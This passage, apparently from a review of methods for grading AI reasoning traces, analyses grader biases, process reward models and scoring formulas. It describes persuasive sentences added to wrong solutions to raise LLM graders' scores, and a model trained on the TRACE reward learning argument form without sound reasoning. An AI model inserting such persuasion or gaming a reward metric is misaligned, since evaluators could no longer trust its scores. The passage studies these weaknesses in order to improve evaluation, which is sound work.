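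Sun and colleagues found that people were only 6.3 percentage points worse at detecting these flaws than at solving such problems, a smaller gap than the models had. The models solved nearly all the problems. They also wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving, whereas people spent less time on grading.

The table's results for people and models are not fully comparable, because people graded only problems derived from GSM8K, the grade-school set, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People also took points off 16.9% of the sound solutions. Subtracting each grader's false-alarm rate from its detection rate gives 57.6 points for people, between 42 and 48 for GPT-5, and at least 73.9 for Claude Fable 5. People still score higher than GPT-5 on this measure, but by less than on detection rate alone.

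### Whether shuffled and shortened solutions are invalid

The results depend heavily on the kind of flaw. The frontier models generally detected circular reasoning but had trouble with shuffled and missing steps. Sun and colleagues give exact figures for three open models, which had instructions to be strict and to mark each solution correct or incorrect:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
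|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

Not every shuffled or shortened solution is clearly invalid, so the low scores in the last two rows are not necessarily damning. One shuffled solution, about Jake watching a 52-hour show from Monday to Friday, begins with "22+11=33 hrs from Mon to Thu" before deriving either 22 or 11. GPT-5.4 gave it full marks, with a comment that mentioned the scrambled order but reported "no real logical flaw or contradiction".

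This went against the grading instructions, which include an example of a wrongly ordered solution that deserves only 1 point. But it isn't obviously a mistake about validity. Every equation in Jake's solution is right, the numbers it needs are all given in the problem or derived in the solution, and no derivation depends on itself. A reader can put the steps in order and get a sound argument. People often state a conclusion before giving their reasons.

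A grader can instead require each step to use only what the problem or earlier steps have established. The iGSM checker does this when it rejects a trace that uses a name before defining it. Jake's solution fails by that standard. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to choose one, and a score based on the stricter rule partly measures how well the solution is organised.

Changing the order of steps is harmless if each step still comes after the steps it depends on. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) reordered solutions this way in *EST-PRM*, and three annotators judged that the reasoning was preserved in 88.7% of the cases they checked. Most failures came from mistakes in identifying which steps depended on which.

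Shortened solutions raise the separate question of how much a reader may fill in. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The shortened solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, "so" Henry rode 25 miles between stops, but it doesn't show the subtraction of 15. As written, 25 does not follow from 40, and this step would fail the same strict rule that the Cork trace failed. Lee and Hockenmaier would call the step valid but incoherent.

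DeepSeek-R1 gave this solution full marks on the assumption that the student had subtracted 15 without writing it down. People detected missing steps at close to chance. They may have overlooked the gaps, or seen them and thought them too small to matter. The scores cannot distinguish these explanations, so part of the low detection rate may reflect disagreement about the standard.

The other two kinds of flaw, missing premises and circularity, are not failures of validity in the logician's sense either. Sun and colleagues point out that when a problem is missing a premise, the answer still follows from the solution's steps. The fault is that the solution invents a premise. A circular argument is formally valid, because every statement follows from itself, but it gives no independent reason for its conclusion.

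The circular solutions also break the rule that the style should stay the same. Sun and colleagues told Gemini to write them in confident, academic language, so graders may have detected some of them by their pompous wording. They made the other three kinds only by deleting or reordering text, which is a cleaner test. VAIR gives good evidence that many graders overlook faulty reasoning behind correct answers, but its detection rates cover more kinds of bad reasoning than invalidity.

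### Process reward models

Even process reward models, which score each step separately, can miss more faulty solutions when the final answer is correct. Sun and colleagues tested three of these models. For the two that produce numerical scores, they counted a solution as flagged if any step scored below 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected 93.8% of faulty solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with correct answers. It also rejected 20.7% of the sound solutions. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step.

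Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that these models give too little weight to context, so a step that is fine by itself gets a high score even when an earlier step is missing. The other is how developers often produce the training labels. They have a language model continue the solution from a given step many times, then label the step with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. If nine out of ten succeed, the step gets 0.9.

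A strong model can repair a gap or a scrambled order as it continues, so a faulty step can get a high label. The label then measures the step's utility rather than its validity. This explanation fits the pattern of results, but Sun and colleagues did not test it by training a model on different labels.

Presentation affects these scores as well. Shihab and colleagues changed 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness alone: adding restatements, reordering steps, and inserting words such as "clearly". If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding *m* steps with an average score of *s* to a solution of *k* steps with an average of *a* changes its score by

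*m*/(*k* + *m*) × (*s* − *a*)

Adding two restatements that each score 0.9 to a four-step solution would raise its average score from 0.6 to 0.7 without improving the argument. Of the five process reward models tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most affected by added steps, which raised its score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering had the strongest effect on Math-Shepherd, an older model, and raised its score by more than 10% in 32.8% of solutions.

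These are clear failures of the presentation test when the reasoning stayed the same. However, Shihab and colleagues labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct, so a solution with a VAIR-style flaw would have counted as correct. Their finding that scores became less closely related to correctness after the edits is therefore about final answers.

### How a correct answer sways the verdict

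According to Sun and colleagues, the models fail because of answer confirmation bias. A grader with this bias solves the problem itself, sees that its answer matches the one in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses faulty steps. The researchers looked for this bias in the graders' written reasoning, in their internal activity, and in the effects of changing that activity.

They first had another model classify each grader's reasoning. Many graders solved the problem themselves before looking at the steps. Some then missed the flaw, and others noticed it but made up a justification for it, as DeepSeek-R1 did with Henry's missing subtraction. Graders made up no such justifications for solutions with wrong answers. The classifications are rough, since they agreed with human labels in only 73% of cases for the grader's method and 75% for its treatment of the flaw. A grader's written reasoning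 may also leave out what determined its verdict.

For the internal evidence, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activity) on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. On new examples of these two kinds, the probe was right about 89% of the time for GPT-oss-20B. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, it was right less than half the time. As the model reasoned about one of these solutions, the probe's estimated probability that the solution was valid rose from about 50% to more than 80%.

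This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's verdict always matched the truth in the training examples. The probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of detecting validity, and it would then fail whenever the verdict was wrong. Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on all three groups, which removes this problem. That probe still did little better than chance on the wrongly accepted solutions.

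That average combines very different results for different kinds of flaw. For shuffled solutions, the second kind of probe was right 84.0% of the time on GPT-oss-20B, although the model rejected only 22.8% of them. Even if the probe was right about every solution the model rejected, it must also have been right about at least 79% of those the model accepted. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model. So GPT-oss-20B seems to detect that steps are out of order and accept the solution anyway, much as GPT-5.4 did explicitly in Jake's case. But the probe may be picking up only that the order is unusual, not that the model represents the argument as invalid.

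In the third experiment, Sun and colleagues increased the final answer of each wrongly accepted solution by 1, so that the firefighters' 9 hours became 10, and recorded the model's internal activity at the answer. They then inserted that activity into the model while it graded the original solution, a technique called patching. Patching changed between 52% and 86% of the "correct" verdicts to "incorrect" across four open models. Changing the answer in the text had about the same effect.

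Patching shows that the answer has a strong causal influence on the verdict, but not that the model would have detected the flaw without the correct answer. In one example, GPT-oss-20B accepted an empty argument for simplifying an algebraic expression. After the patch it rejected the solution, but only because a coefficient in the answer was 22 instead of 21. That error would have justified rejecting even a perfectly argued solution. In the firefighter example, the patched model again described the solution as poorly structured and accepted it because "the answer is correct", even though the answer was now 10.

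A better test would remove the answer and check whether the grader then objects to the faulty step. Scoring the graders' reasons would also help by separating objections to the argument from objections to the answer.

### Fluent traces for wrong answers

A grader that can solve the problem may rely too much on the answer, while one that can't has to rely on the trace and may be misled by how well it reads. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models whether an answer was correct, with and without the trace that led to it. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions each grader accepted. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct.

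| Grader | Accepted without the trace | Accepted with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The weaker graders accepted far more wrong answers when they saw the trace. Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers without the trace and 86% with it. One wrong answer concerned a woman in the video for the Green Day song "21 Guns". The trace put the song on the wrong album at the start but was consistent after that, and this consistency led the weaker graders to accept the answer.

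The stronger graders used the trace to find errors, but some also began rejecting too many correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the trace and 8% with it. On the same questions, the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, all the graders accepted more answers after reading them, so a sufficiently plausible trace can also mislead a strong grader.

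To isolate the effect of fluency, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, into the traces. These sentences gave no reason to change a verdict on the answer, but placing them at the beginning of a trace reduced the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91.0% to 61.0%, and the share that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%. Placing them at the end had less effect.

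Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy influence graders, but the evidence for fluency is better. Changing all four sentences at the beginning from true to false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's from 18.4% to 23.4%. Besides interrupting the flow, a sudden inserted remark about astronomy could also suggest that the model had malfunctioned.

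The graders in these experiments had to judge the answer rather than the argument, and they gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A grader that worked through the steps might be less easily misled. The results are therefore most relevant to systems in which a model gives a quick verdict on a long trace.

### Persuasive language

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences, such as flattery or a claim that most people agreed with the solution, to incorrect solutions of mathematics problems. They then asked 14 models to score the solutions from 0 to 5. The added sentences contained no mathematics, so they should not have raised the scores.

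All 14 models gave higher scores in at least some cases. Among the four models with detailed results, the largest increase was 8.0%, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of problems rising from 3.88 to 4.19. This change is small on a scale of 5, but it could matter when a score is close to the pass mark. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

Hwang and colleagues' summary makes the effects look larger because it counts any increase, even 0.1%, as a success and averages only the successes. Such an average would be positive even if the scores varied at random. GPT-4o's scores rose in 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set and fell in the other 28. A claim of majority support lowered its scores on all six sets. Persuasion did not generally raise GPT-4o's scores, but the model still failed the presentation test, since its verdict changed while the argument stayed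 the same.

They also tried two remedies on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion helped with only some techniques. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the effect of persuasion worse, because the model included the persuasive sentences in its justification. In the syllogism results of Bertolazzi and colleagues, by contrast, written reasoning greatly reduced the effect of plausibility.

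Newer graders have lost some of these weaknesses. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated earlier bias tests on two models from 2024 and five from 2026, asking each to choose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 21 and 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for the two older models, but at most 6 more for the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas the newer models marked them down.

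Because of this reversal, testers should include cases where the better answer is padded. If they pad only the worse answer, a grader that dislikes padding will look unbiased or even more accurate. All five newer models failed the test when the better answer was padded.

Emotional tone still had as much influence as in 2024, and it had a similar effect on typed decision models. These models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, so grading with them takes little compute. When a language model rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

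However, both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one differed mainly in being clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, and preferring the other answer may then be reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed nearly every grader's verdict while others changed almost none. This would make sense if some rewrites had altered more than the tone, but only human judgments of the rewritten answers could establish whether they did.

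They also ran a version of the second test in which they broke the reasoning in the better answer but kept its conclusion. The typical decision model lowered its probability for that answer by 83 percentage points, so it did react to the broken reasoning. The task may have been easier than grading a VAIR solution because the grader could compare the broken argument with a sound one.

### Persuasiveness and winning a debate

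Presentation also influences people. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared how convincing debaters seemed with how often they won under formal rules. Thirteen students and nine systems built on language models took part in 192 debates about British politics. Under the rules, a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater.

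All nine systems ranked above every student for persuasiveness. In the ranking based on wins, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. The most persuasive system came 13th, and the student whom readers found least persuasive came 10th. The order of the two debaters differed between the rankings for 38% of all pairs, compared with an expected 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

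Robinson and colleagues call the second ranking "logical", but it doesn't measure validity directly. A language model lost only if it judged that it had conceded or withdrawn its claim, so a model that refused to concede could do well with bad arguments. Many of the debaters never debated each other, and the study includes no significance tests. The study gives reason to doubt that a persuasive debater will also win under formal rules, but it doesn't show which debaters had the better arguments.

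### When standardising the style doesn't help

Rewriting every trace in a standard style before grading would be an obvious remedy if presentation were the main problem. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *RealMath-Eval* on 224 exam solutions by high-school students, which experts had scored with a detailed marking scheme. For comparison, language models imitating students wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems. The table shows how often a grader's score differed from the experts' by at least two points.

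| Grader | Model-written solutions | Student solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. When a second person scored 50 of the student solutions, the two scores matched in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more.

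Mao and colleagues then rewrote 72 student solutions that a grader had misjudged by at least two points, putting them in a standard format but keeping the reasoning. The new scores were still wrong by at least two points for 64 of them (88.9%) and exactly right for only two. Because the solutions were chosen for their large scoring errors, a few scores might have improved on a second attempt even without the rewrite. Untidy writing therefore seems to explain few of the failures.

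The test is less informative about whether neat presentation raises the scores of bad solutions. In the 64 large disagreements that Mao and colleagues examined for Gemini 3 Pro, the grader was often too generous. It gave partial credit for work that the marking scheme didn't reward, or overlooked a missing condition in the argument. There is no reason to expect that rewriting such a solution neatly would make a lenient grader stricter. Testing whether neatness inflates scores would also require making neat solutions untidy and checking whether their scores fell.

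Changing the instructions didn't help much either. Telling Gemini to verify the solution before scoring it raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini matched the experts' exact score less than 40% of the time, even when given two marked solutions to the same problem.

Mao and colleagues suspect that students' mistakes are hard to grade because they are unlike the mistakes in text written by models. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each step was, based on the most predictable token in it. The average was 0.11 for students' faulty steps and 0.33 for models' faulty steps. Students' mistakes also varied more in content. Their explanation is plausible, but the student solutions differed in other ways too. Software had converted them from handwriting and translated them into English, and some of the errors this introduced could have survived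 the checks.

The model-written solutions are more similar to reasoning traces, and the graders did better on them, but even the best grader was wrong by at least two points on about one solution in eight. Some of these errors were about how many points to deduct for a mistake, which a grader would not need to decide if it only had to judge whether each step follows.

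## Turning separate tests into a score

To score a whole trace from verdicts on its steps, an evaluator has to decide where each step begins and ends, what number to give it, how to combine the scores across steps, and how to combine them across criteria. Any of these decisions can change which of two models scores higher.

### Cutting a trace into steps

A baker makes five trays of 12 loaves, burns a third of the loaves, sells the rest at £2 each and pays £40 for ingredients. Asked for the profit, a model writes:

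1. Five trays of 12 make 60 loaves.
2. A third of 60 is 20, so 20 loaves are burnt.
3. That leaves 60 + 20 = 80 loaves to sell.
4. At £2 each, 80 loaves bring in £160.
5. After paying £40 for ingredients, the baker makes £120.

The third step adds the burnt loaves instead of subtracting them. The right answer is £40.

Suppose a grader gives each of the four good steps 0.95 and the bad one 0.10, for an average of 0.78. If the model had put the first two steps into one sentence and the last two into another, the average over the three steps would be 0.67. If it had spread each good step over two sentences, the average over the nine steps would be 0.86. The argument is the same each time, so the average fails the presentation test.

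Sentences are popular units because a program can find them. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) divide traces into sentences before labelling them. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) split text at full stops and count contradictions between neighbouring sentences. A one-sentence response can't contain such a contradiction, so it gets full marks for coherence even if it contains no reasoning.

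An inference, meaning one conclusion and the premises behind it, is a better unit for judging validity than a sentence, which can contain several inferences or none. But a person or a model has to identify the inferences, and two graders may not agree on them. An evaluator can at least divide a sample of traces into units in two ways and check whether the ranking of models changes.

### Scoring each step

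Steps 4 and 5 of the baker trace follow from step 3, so they are valid even though their conclusions are false. A grader who asks whether each statement is true would fail three steps instead of one, and the average would drop from 0.78 to 0.44. ProcessBench avoids this problem by recording only the earliest error.

Step scores can mean different things. A score of 0.9 may be a classifier's estimate of the probability that the step is right, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, or a point on a scale from poor to excellent. Multiplying the scores makes sense only if they are probabilities.

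An early system that defined its scores explicitly was ReasonEval, which Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. Its classifier gives each step *i* three probabilities that add up to 1: that the step is correct and helps to solve the problem (positive), that it is correct but makes no progress (neutral), and that it is wrong (negative). The step's two scores are

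validity*ᵢ* = *p*(positive) + *p*(neutral)

redundancy*ᵢ* = *p*(neutral)

If the classifier gives step 3 of the baker trace probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, the step's validity is 0.10 and its redundancy is 0.02. "Validity" here means that a step has no mistakes in calculation or logic.

Xia and colleagues describe redundancy as a step's lack of usefulness given that the step is valid, but their formula doesn't quite capture this. For example, a step might have a 0.05 probability of being valid and useful, 0.15 of being valid but redundant, and 0.80 of being invalid. Its redundancy score is only 0.15, but if the step is valid, the probability that it is redundant is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. A low redundancy score can therefore mean either that a step is useful or that it is probably invalid.

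### Combining the steps

ReasonEval gives a solution the validity of its worst step and the redundancy of its most redundant one:

validity of solution = min(validity₁, …, validity*ₙ*)

redundancy of solution = max(redundancy₁, …, redundancy*ₙ*)

The minimum step score reflects that one invalid step can ruin an argument. The table compares it with the mean and the product, using invented scores.

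| Trace | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker trace, one fatal error | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Five sound steps, grader fairly sure | 0.75 each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Five sound steps, grader very sure | 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Thirty sound steps, grader very sure | 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The mean ranks the baker trace above a sound trace that the grader mildly doubts. A fatal error also lowers the mean less in a longer trace, because it is averaged with more good steps.

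The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is right, provided the scores are accurate probabilities and the errors are independent. But it penalises long traces severely. A sound 49-step trace with a score of 0.95 on each step would score as low as the baker trace. Taking the fifth root of the baker trace's product, to adjust for its five steps, gives 0.61, which again hides the fatal error.

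The minimum does best on this example, but it lets a single false alarm fail a whole trace. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will fail about 10% of sound ten-step traces and 63% of sound hundred-step traces. QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems averaged about 456 units, and at that length the grader would fail 99% of sound traces.

The minimum also fails a trace for a mistake that the model later abandoned. ReasoningFlow found that most erroneous steps never connected to the final answer. An evaluator who wants to score the argument for the answer should therefore take the minimum over only the steps on which the answer depends. Scoring fewer steps leaves far fewer chances for false alarms, but the result depends on how accurately someone has linked the steps.

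### Combining the criteria

An average over criteria has the same weakness as an average over steps. Suppose the baker trace scores 0.10 for validity and 1.00 for relevance, since every step is about the profit, while a sound trace full of detours scores 0.95 for validity and 0.10 for relevance. The averages are 0.55 and 0.53, so the invalid trace ranks higher. Giving validity more weight makes this rarer, but enough relevance can still make up for some loss of validity.

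A gate keeps high relevance from offsetting an invalid step. The evaluator first checks whether each trace passes on validity, then uses relevance only to compare the traces that do. Another option is to report a profile, with a separate result for each criterion. ReasonEval does this with two scores, so a trace can't make up for an invalid step by being concise.

A profile of separate results is more useful than a single score when readers need the results for different purposes. Someone who will build on a proof cares most about validity, while a teacher choosing a model solution also cares about redundancy. A developer fixing a model needs to know which kind of failure is common. A single score is sometimes unavoidable, as when a program must pick one of 16 solutions, but the evaluator can still publish the profile alongside it.

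Extra criteria do not always add information. Şenol and colleagues scored seven models on 975 questions for correctness, consistency, robustness, local coherence, efficiency and stability, then combined the scores with seven sets of weights. Six of the seven sets produced the same ranking. The seventh, meant for small devices, gave half the weight to efficiency.

This happened largely because correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency all depend on the final answer. These four measures tend to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.93 across 28 combinations of model and benchmark. With equal weights, they make up two-thirds of the total. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had the highest coherence of the seven models and the lowest total.

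An earlier version of the study found that the weights changed the rankings substantially. Şenol and colleagues then corrected how their program extracted and compared answers. It had, for example, accepted the "d" in "drastic" as the multiple-choice answer D. Most of the changes in ranking then disappeared, so faulty scoring had caused them rather than real differences between the criteria.

### TRACE and the form of an argument

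Kim and Yang use Toulmin's parts of an argument to score traces without an answer key. A small classifier gives each sentence one or more of eight labels, or none. Six come from Toulmin: claim, data, warrant, backing (support for the warrant), qualifier (an expression of certainty or doubt) and rebuttal (a counterargument or exception). The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking. The score is

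TRACE = 0.7*V* + 0.3*C*

*V*, called "state validity", is the average score of the sentences. A sentence scores 1 if its labels match an approved set, such as "claim" or "data and warrant". Otherwise its score is its highest overlap with any approved set, which is the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels across both sets. For example, a sentence labelled as both a claim and a qualifier shares one of two labels with the approved set "claim", so it scores 0.5. A sentence labelled only as a rebuttal, or only as monitoring, scores 0.

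*C* measures the transitions between the labels of neighbouring sentences:

*C* = ½[(good − bad)/total + 1]

Data followed by a claim is a good transition, while monitoring followed by a qualifier is a bad one. Most others are neutral.

Here are the scores for three short traces about Pip, if the classifier assigns the obvious labels:

| Trace | Labels | *V* | *C* | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pip lives in Cork. Therefore Pip has feathers." | Data; claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
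| "Pip is a wren. So Pip probably has feathers." | Data; claim and qualifier | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Pip lives in Cork. But that has no bearing on feathers." | Data; rebuttal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The invalid argument gets a perfect score, and the trace that points out what is wrong with it gets the lowest, because the formula doesn't measure whether the data support the claim.

One of Kim and Yang's examples has the same problem. GPT-oss-20B had to diagnose a man who had been withdrawn for six weeks and believed that aliens were sending him messages. It recalled that schizophreniform disorder lasts one to six months, ruled out brief reactive psychosis because there was no stressful event, and ruled out schizophrenia because six weeks was too short. The diagnosis was right, but the score was only 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the answer to recall rather than systematic deduction. But ruling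 out alternatives is a good way to reach a diagnosis, and the two sentences that ruled them out scored 0 because of their labels.

Their other example, a chemistry trace with a false premise about how fast oxygen reacts in acid, scored 0.86 although its answer was wrong. This is less of a problem for a measure of validity, since a valid argument can have a false premise, and Kim and Yang say clearly that TRACE doesn't measure factual correctness. The name "state validity" is more misleading, because TRACE doesn't measure validity in the logical sense either.

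The labels are also uncertain. On 400 sentences labelled by three researchers, the classifier's F1 score averaged 0.666 across the eight labels. It was highest for qualifiers, which are hedges (0.821), and lowest for warrants, which connect evidence to conclusion (0.547). The researchers often disagreed too (Cohen's kappa was 0.672), so some of the errors reflect unclear categories.

The main evidence for TRACE is a correlation of 0.74 between a model's average score on a benchmark and its accuracy there, across 273 combinations of seven models and 39 benchmarks. But Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the one whose scores correlated best with accuracy. They also chose the weight of 0.7 partly because it gave nearly the highest correlation. Unless they set some benchmarks aside for a final test, the 0.74 is partly a result of this selection.

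The averages could also be related because models express more doubt on harder benchmarks, where they get more answers wrong. The differences between individual traces are much smaller. Depending on the subject, traces with right answers scored on average 0.038 to 0.071 higher than traces with wrong ones. Kim and Yang used TRACE to predict which of two mathematics responses GPT-4.1 would prefer, and it was right 64.4% of the time.

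Training with TRACE as a reward gave mixed results. Adding it to a reward for correct answers and longer traces raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.7%. When TRACE was the only reward, the traces shrank to one claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When length was rewarded too, the model wrote well-structured but irrelevant arguments. These experiments are the clearest evidence that TRACE measures whether a trace is written in the form of a confident argument. That form may often accompany good reasoning, but a model can learn to produce it without reasoning well.

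### Rubrics, failure lists and issue trees

A rubric describes what a grader should look for and how to score it. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, GPT-4o-mini uses a rubric to give each trace 1 to 5 points on each of four criteria: faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. "Faithfulness" here means that the trace is internally consistent and has no hidden leaps. It doesn't cover whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer. The trace's score is the average of (*s* − 1)/4 over the four criteria, where *s* is the number of points for a criterion.

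A trace with 2 points for faithfulness and 5 for everything else would score 0.81, even though 2 points indicates "significant logical flaws" under the rubric. Scores on the criteria rarely differ this much. Across models and benchmarks, the correlations between faithfulness, coherence and utility were between 0.90 and 0.98, so the average is mostly one general impression counted three times and factuality counted once. These correlations are between group results, though, and scores for individual traces may vary more.

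The rubric also mixes validity with tidiness. One problem was to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. The model's trace first gave the factor as 4, then as 12 by another method. It identified the conflict, checked again and reached the right answer, 23. The trace received 2 out of 5 on every criterion, partly for repetition and expressions of confusion. The first attempt was wrong, but the check exposed the error and the final argument was sound.

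*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of failures instead of a scale. The researchers gave six models alerts from a cloud computing system and asked for the three most likely causes of the fault. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 traces for 16 kinds of failure. Seven are general, such as fabricated evidence, internal contradiction and invalid inference. Four concern fault-finding, such as blaming the component that reported a problem. Five concern procedure, such as keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts.

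GPT-5 also rated the severity of each failure, usually from 1 to 5. But for most failures that affect single hypotheses, the rating mainly reflects how many hypotheses contain the failure. One piece of fabricated evidence in one hypothesis gets a 1, even if that hypothesis depends on it entirely, while minor fabrications in every hypothesis get a 5. Adding up these ratings would not measure how badly the arguments fail, and Riddell and colleagues sensibly analyse the failures separately.

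Even without a total, the way they combined results had the strange effect that traces relying on insufficient evidence were more likely to contain a correct diagnosis. A trace counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as having the failure if any of the three was poorly supported. A trace with a good first guess and two weak ones, added because the task required three, could therefore count as both. Comparing each hypothesis's correctness with its own failures would avoid this.

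The third approach starts from an expert's solution. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, collected 24,406 judgments in Korean civil and administrative cases. They used a language model to arrange the issues in each case as a tree. In one case, an insurer has to pay only if a death was an insured accident, which depends on whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external.

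The model being tested reads the facts and predicts the court's order. A correct order earns 5 points. If the tree has *N* issues below the main claim, each issue that the trace discusses earns 2/*N* points, and reaching the court's conclusion on it earns another 3/*N*. With four issues, a trace that discusses three, gets two of them right and predicts the wrong order scores 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 3 out of 10.

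A trace that predicts the right order without discussing any issue scores 5, the same as one that gets every issue right but the order wrong. The total is so poor a measure of reasoning that the points for the issues should be reported separately. Those points also depend on the court's analysis, so a good argument that the court did not consider earns no points. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximise the total, it got more orders and issues right but discussed fewer issues, a drop that the total alone would not have shown.

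| Method | What the grader records | How the results combine | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Filtered Reasoning Score* | Four ratings from 1 to 5 | Average | 78% of ratings within one point of a person's |
| Riddell and colleagues | 16 failures, with severity | No total | Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on 30 traces |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether the trace covers each issue and gets it right | Points out of 10 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 between two groups of lawyers, and 0.62–0.74 between GPT or Gemini models and lawyers |

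The figures use different statistics, so they don't show which method is most reliable. The 78% is less impressive than it looks, because two people choosing ratings from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The kappa of 0.92 comes from only 30 traces that GPT-5 had already annotated, and if the two reviewers could see its labels, they may have been inclined to agree.

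The legal figures come from 44 responses. Alpha measures agreement after correcting for chance, and 0.67 is a common minimum for reliable data. The lawyers clearly exceeded that minimum, but only some models reached it, and a model with 4 billion parameters scored just 0.20. The models were generally more lenient than the lawyers because they accepted incorrect legal concepts that resembled the right one. Half the points depend on the court's order, so agreement on the issues alone may be lower.

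Specific questions seem to help. When Lee and colleagues showed the models the full judgment and asked for one overall score from 0 to 10, the models agreed with each other less than when they judged each issue separately.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

An evaluator who knows a grader's detection rate and false-alarm rate can estimate the true share of invalid traces. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

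Let *x* be the true share of invalid traces, *d* the grader's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The flagged traces consist of invalid ones that the grader caught and valid ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = *xd* + (1 − *x*)*f*

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a grader flags 20% of a model's correctly answered problems. In the VAIR tests of planted flaws, Claude Fable 5 detected 83.4% of the flaws and GPT-5 detected 51.6%. False-alarm rates ranged from 3.4% to 9.5% across the models tested. The table shows what the 20% would mean at the extremes of these rates.

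| Detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Calculation | Estimated share of invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.4% | 9.5% | 10.5 / 73.9 | 14% |
| 51.6% | 9.5% | 10.5 / 42.1 | 25% |
| 83.4% | 3.4% | 16.6 / 80.0 | 21% |
| 51.6% | 3.4% | 16.6 / 48.2 | 34% |

A weaker grader also makes the estimate less precise. With 500 traces, the 95% margin of error on a flagged rate of 20% is about 3.5 percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, the correction widens the margin to about 5 points for the stronger grader and 8 for the weaker one. Uncertainty about the error rates would widen both margins further.

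The correction doesn't identify which traces are invalid. In the first row of the table, about 41% of the flagged traces would be false alarms. An evaluator could report the 14% estimate for the model as a whole but should not treat each flagged trace as invalid.

All these estimates assume that the grader's error rates carry over from the test set to the new traces. This is doubtful for VAIR, which contains four kinds of planted flaw in roughly equal numbers. GPT-oss-20B detected 93.7% of circular solutions but only 41.1% of those with a missing step. Suppose it flags 20% of some new traces and has a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. Then about 12% of the traces are invalid if all the flaws are circular arguments, and 33% if they are all missing steps.

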